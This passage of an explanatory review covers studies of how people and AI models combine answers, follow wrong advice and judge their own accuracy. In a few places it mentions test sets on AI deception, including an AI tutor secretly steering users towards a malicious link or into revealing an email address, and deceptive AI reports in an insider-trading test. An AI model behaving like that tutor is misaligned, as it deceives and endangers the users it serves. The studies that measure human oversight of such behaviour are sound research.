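The simplest rule uses the model's answer if its corrected confidence reaches the threshold, and the people's answer otherwise. A more cautious rule uses the people's answer only if the model's confidence is both below the threshold and lower than theirs. If the threshold is 60%, the model's confidence is 55% and the people's is 50%, the simplest rule uses the people's answer and the cautious rule uses the model's.

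The table shows the scores on the test questions. The last column is for a rule with separate thresholds for the person and the model. This rule tied with one other for the best overall score.

| Questions (number tested) | People, majority answer | GPT-5-mini | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a web search (180) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long reading passages (180) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
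| Mixed reasoning puzzles (232) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (88) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (88) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| All, including three sets on AI deception (952) | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions out of 952, three that needed a web search and one from GPQA. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. A standard test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from no gain. The team had aimed for at least 1,500 questions, based on the larger gain in the fact-checking study, but they set some aside to tune the rules, which left fewer for the test.

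People in this study could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. Their scores may therefore be higher than if they had worked alone, and their errors may overlap more with the model's.

### Why routing captured so little

Part of the problem was that the people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have added only about 9 points. The real rules added less than a twentieth of that.

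A model's low confidence is a poor guide to which questions to hand to people, because those questions are often hard for people as well. On 122 test questions chosen because GPT-5-mini was least confident about them, the model scored 37.7% and the people's majority answer scored 35.2%, so handing over all of them would have lowered accuracy. A useful rule for handing over questions has to predict when the person knows better, which is harder than predicting when the model might be wrong.

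People miss other errors because the model is confident about them. Researchers can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this would be 50%. For GPT-5-mini, it was about 80% on the general benchmark but close to 50% on questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Correcting the confidence scores can't fix that, because right and wrong answers have about the same scores.

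*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports a larger test that gave routing more room to succeed. It used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI. In some, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a robot should refuse a household task. The researchers chose tasks on which a trial model scored below 70%, so the results don't show how much room for improvement remains on ordinary exams.

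Sonnet and panels of three people were about equally accurate overall, and a perfect chooser, which picks the correct side whenever either is right, would have scored 78.0%. On the 3,163 questions kept for testing, choosing the side whose answers agreed more closely scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet, 64.6% for the panels and 79.1% for a perfect chooser. The 0.9-point gain over Sonnet is complementarity and was statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of what a perfect chooser would have added.

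The gain wasn't consistent across tasks, either. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, confidence measure and type of help given to people. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better of the person and the model.

Some combination rules hardly used the people's answers. One predicted each side's chance of being right and chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 questions that only the people got right. Another rejected 39 human corrections on unsafe household tasks because Sonnet's wrong answers were unanimous. Agreement between people also caused errors on some logic puzzles, where two people's shared wrong answer, "unknown", outweighed the model's correct but less consistent one.

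The researchers also asked a language model to assign each question to the AI or to people based on the question's content, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' study, such as people's success with simple facts they can look up. This did no better on average than always using the AI or always using people. People's strengths in one set of tasks poorly predicted their strengths in the next.

These results come from closely connected projects. Rishub Jain was the first author of the fact-checking study and led both larger studies. Other teams might find better rules, but nobody in this line of work has yet achieved most of the available gain.

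### Showing people the model's best candidates

Another approach is to help people before they answer. In *top-candidate assistance*, the model lists its most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the person makes the final choice. Seeing alternatives might help people notice when the model's top answer is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested this with two candidates on the 122 low-confidence questions. This raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, to just above the model's. The table shows where the gain came from.

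| | Questions the model got right (46) | Questions the model got wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| People without the candidates | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People with two candidates | 60.9% | 24.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people accepting the model's right answers. Their accuracy also rose 5 points on questions the model got wrong, but that rise was small enough to be chance. By the earlier formula, with *a* at 60.9% and *b* at 24.6%, people can beat a model only if it scores below about 38.6%. This one scored 37.7%, so they beat it by less than a point. With the same *a* and *b*, they would fall far behind a model that scored 70%.

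The candidates helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to a likely explanation in a long text. On tedious tasks, a wrong candidate could tempt people to skip work they might otherwise have done correctly. People also tended to focus on the first candidate and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tried to prevent this by showing people three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list still chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of AI deception and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. The reasons given for each candidate may have revealed which one the model ranked first, or the wrong answers may have been more convincing.

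The effect also varied widely by task. Panels with the candidates scored over 30 points higher on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but 26 points lower on factual questions. The model produced its candidates for the factual questions without searching the web, so people may have accepted outdated or invented facts they would otherwise have looked up.

### Splitting the question into parts

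*Subtask delegation* gives people only the parts of a question that are difficult for the model. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer any part on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. It created an average of about nine parts per question and sent a fifth of them to people.

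Delegation worked best when a question consisted of separate steps. On 20 factual questions, such as those that require finding a date and then who took office that year, delegation scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model. On 12 GPQA questions, delegation got one right, compared with six for people's majority answer. Many of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. In some cases the model answered every part with high confidence and without help, but still reached the wrong conclusion.

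Delegation failed on all 17 questions about deceptive AI. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none were about what mattered, which was whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Over all 122 low-confidence questions, delegation scored 29.5%, below both the people's majority answer and the model.

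In the later study, researchers told the model to explain how each part related to the overall goal. Panels using this version scored 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help. But on one large set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, and in most sessions it left none blank. People were mostly reviewing the model's answers rather than supplying information it lacked.

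### Assisted people corrected fewer errors

Overall accuracy can change little even when the questions people get right change a lot. The next table splits the panels' accuracy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by whether the model was right when it answered separately. The overall scores and the middle column are published figures, and the first column is calculated from them.

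| | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtask delegation with Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, people agreed more often with the model's right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones. The panels that saw Sonnet's candidates were almost as accurate overall as those without help, but much less useful as a check on Sonnet. The share of all questions that the panel got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% without help to about 7% with the candidates. Oracle selection, which counts a question as correct if either the panel or Sonnet got it right, would therefore score only about 72% with the assisted panels, compared with 78% for the unassisted ones.

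The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, not as one randomised experiment, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random. People in the assisted groups might therefore have been less skilled at finding errors or less willing to look things up. The pattern is more convincing because it appeared with two models and two kinds of help. Still, only random assignment could show how much of the drop the help caused.

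The researchers also found two mistakes that had distorted their early results, and the published figures correct both. On one set of factual questions, unassisted panels had about seven members and assisted panels about three, which made the help look harmful because larger panels tend to be more accurate. On another set, a program had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers for small differences in formatting, but almost none of the answers from people using delegation. This difference accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that set.

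### Where people still catch models' mistakes

Complementarity has become hard to find on standard exams because the models make so few errors. Stanford HAI reported scores of at least 87% for the leading models on MMLU-Pro, so even a person who corrected every error and introduced none could add at most 13 points. GPT-5-mini had more room to improve on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but most people in Xu and colleagues' study had even less knowledge of those subjects than the model.

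High model scores have also limited which tests researchers can use. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* considered more than forty tests, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that a model already did too well on it. For example, the trial model scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden flaws in computer code.

On the tests that remained, people's useful corrections came mostly from particular kinds of question. Among clearly described household tasks for a robot, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

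People were also better at recognising honest behaviour in one test about insider trading. Sonnet wrongly labelled 31 of the AI's honest reports as deceptive when people judged them correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. However, Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed. In conversations with manipulative AI tutors, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed social tricks, such as gradually steering someone towards revealing a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links.

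Some corrections may depend more on the test's format than on knowledge. In the test about different cultures, each question had four statements to mark true or false, and usually only one was true. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right in 96 of the 119 cases where only the person or only Sonnet was right. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 such cases. People may have noticed that usually only one statement was true, which would help them on this test but not on questions where several could be true.

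On seven of the eight sets of questions, the panels corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

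## How often do people accept a wrong answer from the AI?

In one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot accepted about 80% of its wrong answers. The researchers had deliberately made half of the chatbot's answers wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often people encounter wrong answers in ordinary use.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Everyone answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. People typed their answers instead of choosing from options.

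Participants with AI could choose whether to open a chat with GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. The table shows the share of puzzles people got right in the first experiment and in the third, which also tested the effect of pay and feedback.

| | No AI | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
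|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include people who never opened the chat. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on about 53% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and accepted its answer 79.8% of those times. So they submitted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. When the chatbot was set to be right, people who opened the chat accepted its answer 92.7% of the time.

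The drop from 46% to 31.5% came almost entirely from people who opened the chat. They accepted the wrong answer on about 80% of the wrong-advice puzzles, so they can't have got more than about 20% right. For the overall score to be 31.5%, people who left the chat closed must have scored at least 44%, close to the score of the group without AI.

Even this chatbot helped on balance. People's scores with right advice and with wrong advice average about 51%, compared with 46% for people without AI. Right advice raised accuracy by 25 points, while wrong advice lowered it by only 14, partly because people already got more than half of the puzzles wrong on their own.

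### Time limits, pay and trust

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% without AI, and from 52% to 39% with it. People who opened the chat accepted wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). They accepted right answers less often with the limit (67%) than without it (80%), but this change wasn't reliably different from the change for wrong answers.

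A correct answer from the chatbot could more than make up for the lack of time. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with a time limit answered 71% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for those without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all its answers.

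Pay and feedback raised accuracy on puzzles answered without AI by even more, from 42% to 64%. As a result, wrong advice lowered the paid group's accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, and the unpaid group's by about 12. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but there is no sign that pay and feedback made the drop smaller.

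The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%, so people evidently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which model to trust.

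In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for someone whose trust was one standard deviation higher. That is, for example, the difference between accepting 80% of wrong answers and accepting about 93%. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so a good experience with the chatbot may also have raised their trust.

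### Is it "cognitive surrender"?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of the work but still judge the result, as they might with a calculator. The idea is part of a larger theory in which AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation.

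When someone opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong, accepting its answer counted as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle counted as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one.

Like the loose count of overreliance described earlier, this measure includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. Many probably would have, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give on these puzzles.

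The share of right answers lost is a better guide to the chatbot's influence than the acceptance rate. Suppose the people who opened the chat in the first experiment would have got 46% right on their own, like the group without AI. With wrong advice, they got at most 20% right, so they lost at least 56% of the right answers they would have given. That is well below the 80% acceptance rate but still a large effect.

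People may also accept an answer because the argument for it convinces them. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than just being told its answer, so the arguments must have had some influence. However, in their first experiment, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. People seem to have considered the arguments but not been good at telling sound ones from unsound ones.

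Accepting the answer can be reasonable even for someone who isn't convinced by the argument. Buchak, in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, argues that it can be rational to defer to an authority against one's own reasoning. A person who knows that chatbots usually solve short puzzles correctly, and who hasn't been told about this one's hidden instructions, has a good reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor performance on this kind of puzzle may come from rational processes.

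If people deferred to the chatbot only because they had good reason to think it reliable, they should defer less once they discover that it isn't. They did defer less in the third experiment, but those with pay and feedback still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. However, they had little evidence that the chatbot was unreliable. Each person had it for six puzzles, and it was wrong on about three, so someone who opened the chat half the time would have seen only one or two errors.

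In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had four conversations in which the model was wrong every time, and learned the correct answer after each. The model still persuaded them 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 95% for a model that had been right four times. The fifth conversation was about a question they had been very unsure of, and the researchers estimate that people would have switched answers about 40% of the time by chance. The model's record of wrong answers had therefore clearly reduced its influence but not eliminated it.

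### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most exam-style studies require an answer to every question. In ordinary life, people can admit that they don't know, which is often better than acting on a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people on how AI affects this choice.

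Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that few websites were likely to mention, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would usually invent an answer.

In the first experiment, people who could ask the model directly declined to answer 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. In the repeat, people answered "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 3% of questions with AI and 44% without it.

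People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across all the conditions where researchers measured accuracy but didn't pay for it, people got 27.5% of questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer. Under these terms, a person should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows the results of the experiment that reminded people of the terms before every question. The last column is calculated from the other two.

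| | Right | "I don't know" or blank | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 27.8% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
| AI available, no payment | 10.5% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 26.9% | 40.7% | 32.4% |
| AI available, payment | 16.0% | 7.8% | 76.2% |

Without payment, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 of those points came from answers that would otherwise have been "I don't know", and 17 from answers that would otherwise have been right.

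Payment made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and got more questions right. But they still scored far below people without AI. Under the payment terms, the average person with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it. The basic fee for taking part was £0.30.

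The other two experiments with payment gave similar results. With AI, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17% in one and from 7% to 14% in the other. Payment had a smaller and less consistent effect on how often people answered "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage people to admit ignorance, and that the AI would weaken this effect. The AI didn't weaken it in any of the three experiments, and payment and AI access affected the number of "I don't know" answers largely independently.

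These results come from one kind of question and an AI that was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, and that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as far when the advice is usually right. They also gave the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. With one of those models, the same readiness to accept advice could have raised people's scores.

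### From a follow rate to expected harm

An experiment with planted errors measures *susceptibility*, or what people do when they receive a wrong answer. How often AI misleads people in ordinary use also depends on how often the model is wrong, how often people ask it and whether they would have been right without it. In ChatBench, which had no planted errors, people changed 10% of their right first answers to wrong ones. That figure isn't comparable with the 80%, because it is a share of all the questions people first got right, including those the chatbot also got right.

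The 80% rate also covers only people who chose to open the chat, who tended to trust AI more. People who didn't open it might have rejected more of its answers. Comparing everyone with access to everyone without it avoids this problem, because Shaw and Nave assigned access at random. The last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments also avoids it, because the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Without payment, only 1% of responses were "I don't know", so their result doesn't depend on who chooses to ask.

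To illustrate an 80% follow rate, suppose someone asks a chatbot about every question on a 100-question test and responds as the chat users did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. They would get 46% right without the chatbot. With it, they would get 93% right on questions where the model is correct, up 47 points, and 20% right where it is wrong, down 26 points.

| Model accuracy | Wrong answers the person accepts | Right answers lost through bad advice | Right answers gained through good advice | Final score |
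|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 13 | 23 | 56 |
| 90% | 8 | 2.6 | 42 | 85 |
| 98% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 46 | 91 |

The follow rate is the same in every row, but the number of right answers lost falls from 13 to less than one. At these rates, asking the chatbot improves the person's score if the chatbot is right more than about 35% of the time.

People may accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors. This matters little to one person taking this test, because even someone who accepted every answer from the 98% model would lose at most two answers they would otherwise have gotten right. It matters more across many users. If people asked the same model a million such questions, they would accept about 16,000 wrong answers and lose about 5,000 they would otherwise have gotten right. One wrong answer about a drug dose could do more harm than all the wrong answers about puzzles.

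### How often people reject right answers

The person in this example also rejects about 7% of the model's right answers. Over 100 questions, with a model that is right half the time, they would reject about 4 right answers and accept 40 wrong ones. With the 98% model, they would reject about 7 right answers and accept fewer than 2 wrong ones. Underreliance would then lead to more mistakes than overreliance, even though they reject only 7% of right answers and accept 80% of wrong ones.

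The 7% may also be too low for many situations. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without a time limit did not adopt about 20% of the right answers they received. And these rates include only people who chose to ask for advice, who are more likely to want it than people who receive it automatically.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed people AI advice whether they wanted it or not. The 240 participants, who all had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, looked at listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. The advice came from GPT-5.1, which had already judged every listing, and the researchers selected listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Three automotive experts decided the correct answers.

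People rejected right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. Since the advice was right on 75% of trials and wrong on 25%, they rejected about 28% of the right advice (20.8 / 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25). The last column shows these rates.

| | Share of all trials | Share of the AI's right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 54.2% | 72% of right answers |
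| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 20.8% | 28% of right answers |
| Accepted wrong advice (overreliance) | 15.3% | 61% of wrong answers |
| Rejected wrong advice | 9.7% | 39% of wrong answers |

People were more than twice as likely to accept advice when it was wrong (overreliance) as to reject it when it was right (underreliance). But rejecting right advice caused more mistakes, about 21 in every 100 decisions, compared with about 15 from accepting wrong advice. People were right on 63.9% of decisions, about 11 points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

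People could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 30.5% of the advice and scored about 4 points higher than the roughly 60% they would have scored by rejecting the same share at random. That gain was far too small to justify rejecting so much advice. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the advice made people more accurate than they would have been alone.

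Mishra and colleagues also varied how much of the AI's assessment people could see. Some saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, an explanation, or both. Accuracy was 61.8% with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest. People rejected 44% of wrong advice with the simplest display and 35% with the fullest, although that difference could be due to chance. They scored higher with the fullest display mainly because they accepted more of the AI's advice, which was usually right, and there was no sign that they had become better at finding errors.

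When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them to people raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

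People's view of their own expertise can also make them reject good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. The advice was always appropriate, so every rejection was underreliance. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

When the AI advised on every decision, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on. The AI gave no bad advice that could explain the decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendations against one's own judgement. They cite a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. Radiologists in two of the departments found this comparison so demanding that they stopped using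 the AI's input in their final judgements.

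## Can people tell when an AI-assisted answer is wrong?

People's confidence in their AI-assisted answers is only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, participants were nearly as confident in their mistakes as in their right answers, and they greatly overestimated their scores. In a follow-up, people working without AI showed a similarly small difference in confidence and overestimated their scores by about as much.

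### Twenty questions from a law school test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each question appeared beside a chat with GPT-4o. People had to send at least one message per question, and a button let them copy the question and its options. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right.

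Participants using AI got an average of 12.98 questions right, compared with 9.45 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI and 13.65 for GPT-4o alone over 100 runs. This pattern, in which people do better with AI but not better than the AI alone, is called augmentation without complementarity. Participants scored about 3 percentage points lower than the model, compared with 10 points in ChatBench, where people had to retype the questions. This study's copy button may explain part of the difference, since about three-quarters of the 11,944 messages closely matched the exam text.

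More than half of the participants (136) scored higher than GPT-4o's average, but 59 of them got exactly 14 right, and nobody got more than 16.

Participants thought they had got 16.5 right on average, which was higher than the best actual score. They had predicted 16.0 before starting, so answering the questions hadn't made their estimates more realistic. They also thought GPT-4o alone would have got nearly 18 right, although a few impossible answers above 20 must have raised that average. Most participants (59%) said they had relied heavily on the chatbot, and anyone who submits a chatbot's answers while overrating the chatbot will overrate their own score too.

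### What the confidence ratings mean

Average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well each person's confidence separated the two using the *area under the curve* (AUC), the measure described earlier for GPT-5-mini. AUC is how often a person is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one, and it runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average AUC was 0.62.

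Suppose someone has answered 100 questions, 30 of them wrongly, and has time to recheck 20. If they choose at random, they will find about 6 errors. If they choose the 20 answers they feel least sure of, an AUC of 0.62 means they will find about 9 errors and miss about 21. This assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width.

Of the 246 participants, 36 were at least as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. For some of them, this may be due to chance, because participants gave only about seven wrong answers each on average, too few to measure the difference precisely.

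*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an older experiment, also found that people could be confident in their mistakes. Participants judged whether claims were true. Those who saw retrieved passages or a model's explanations had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Those who saw neither had low confidence whether they were right or wrong.

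### Does AI make people more overconfident?

The first LSAT study provides only weak evidence on this question because its unaided sample came from a different project. The two groups may have differed in who took part, how carefully they worked and what they expected. Dolan (2025) points out in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that the second study fixed this by including its own unaided group. The correction also changed one of the findings.

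For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people, half of whom could use GPT-4o. They promised participants a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores, then paid everyone £0.50. The table compares the results.

| | Study 1, with GPT-4o | Study 2, with GPT-4o | Study 2, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
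| Estimated score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The outside sample was a fair baseline for accuracy, since its average of 9.45 was close to the new group's 9.71, but it was a poor baseline for overconfidence. In Study 1, AI users' tendency to overrate themselves was about twice that of the outside sample, according to a statistical model. In Study 2, people with and without AI overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, because AI raised actual scores by 3.6 questions and estimated scores by 3.5.

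Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the smaller sample in Study 2. But Study 2 also had the better comparison group, so it deserves more weight on this question. Neither the overestimate nor the AUC was clearly worse with AI in that study, so it doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's news release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Koch's (2026) review of this and related work, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, also concludes that AI can make people worse at judging their own performance.

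Study 2 also has weaknesses. If each group started with 250 people, the researchers excluded 43 from the unaided group but only 5 from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. AI users also had less room to overestimate their scores, which were closer to the maximum of 20. The researchers accounted for this limit in their statistical model and still found no clear difference between the groups.

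AI raised people's confidence. People using AI were more confident in their wrong answers (83) than unaided people were in their right ones (78). Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there when they no longer had the AI. How confident someone sounds is therefore a poor reason to trust an answer they reached with AI.

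### Do the weakest performers overestimate most?

In the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, people who do badly on a test overestimate their performance the most, while those who do well overestimate it less or even underestimate it. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used AI, but researchers disagree about how much of the effect is real.

Part of the pattern can arise by chance. Someone who has a bad day scores below their usual level, so if they estimate their usual score, they will seem to overrate themselves even if they know their ability well. Someone who has a lucky day will seem to underrate themselves. Sorting people by their scores therefore produces some of the pattern even when everyone is equally good at self-assessment. Some researchers think this kind of statistical artefact explains most of the effect, while others have found the effect in large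 samples and think it is real.

To deal with this, the LSAT researchers fitted a model in which a person's perceived skill equals:

(actual skill + bias) / noise

*Bias* is a group's general tendency to overrate itself. If *noise* is 1, people's estimates rise in step with their skill. If it is greater than 1, their estimates rise less than their skill does, so weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones. In Study 1, noise was 1.78 for the outside sample and 1.01 for AI users. The table shows what those figures imply for people at three levels of accuracy.

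| Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy, no AI | Estimated accuracy, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates by 13 points and the strong one underestimates by 7. With AI, all three overestimate by 10 to 17 points. Study 2 found a smaller difference in the same direction. Noise was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

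The simple averages still show the familiar pattern among AI users, with low scorers overestimating their scores more than high scorers. In Study 1, the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by an average of 4.5 questions and the 22 highest scorers by 1.7. The claim that this effect disappears therefore depends on the statistical model.

More than half of the AI users scored 14, 15 or 16, probably because so many relied on the same chatbot. This clustering would also be expected to flatten the pattern, because a score is then a weaker measure of the person's own skill. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how well they were doing.

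### Does knowing more about AI help?

AI users also completed a 31-item questionnaire about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical skill with it. People who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. In Study 1, someone whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation above average overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. Self-rated technical understanding was almost unrelated to actual scores.

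The studies can't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Aalto University quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People rated their own literacy, so those who tend to overrate themselves may have overrated both their knowledge of AI and their test scores. Testing people's knowledge of AI would help separate the two explanations.

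### What people infer from the model's explanation

Chatbot users usually see an answer and an explanation, but not the probability the model assigns to the answer being right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information people lose as a result. Their 2024 paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the US. Some saw MMLU questions with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions with short answers from GPT-4o mini. Each person read 40 questions, with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

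For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence using the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D. If it gave C a probability of 46% and the other options less, its answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

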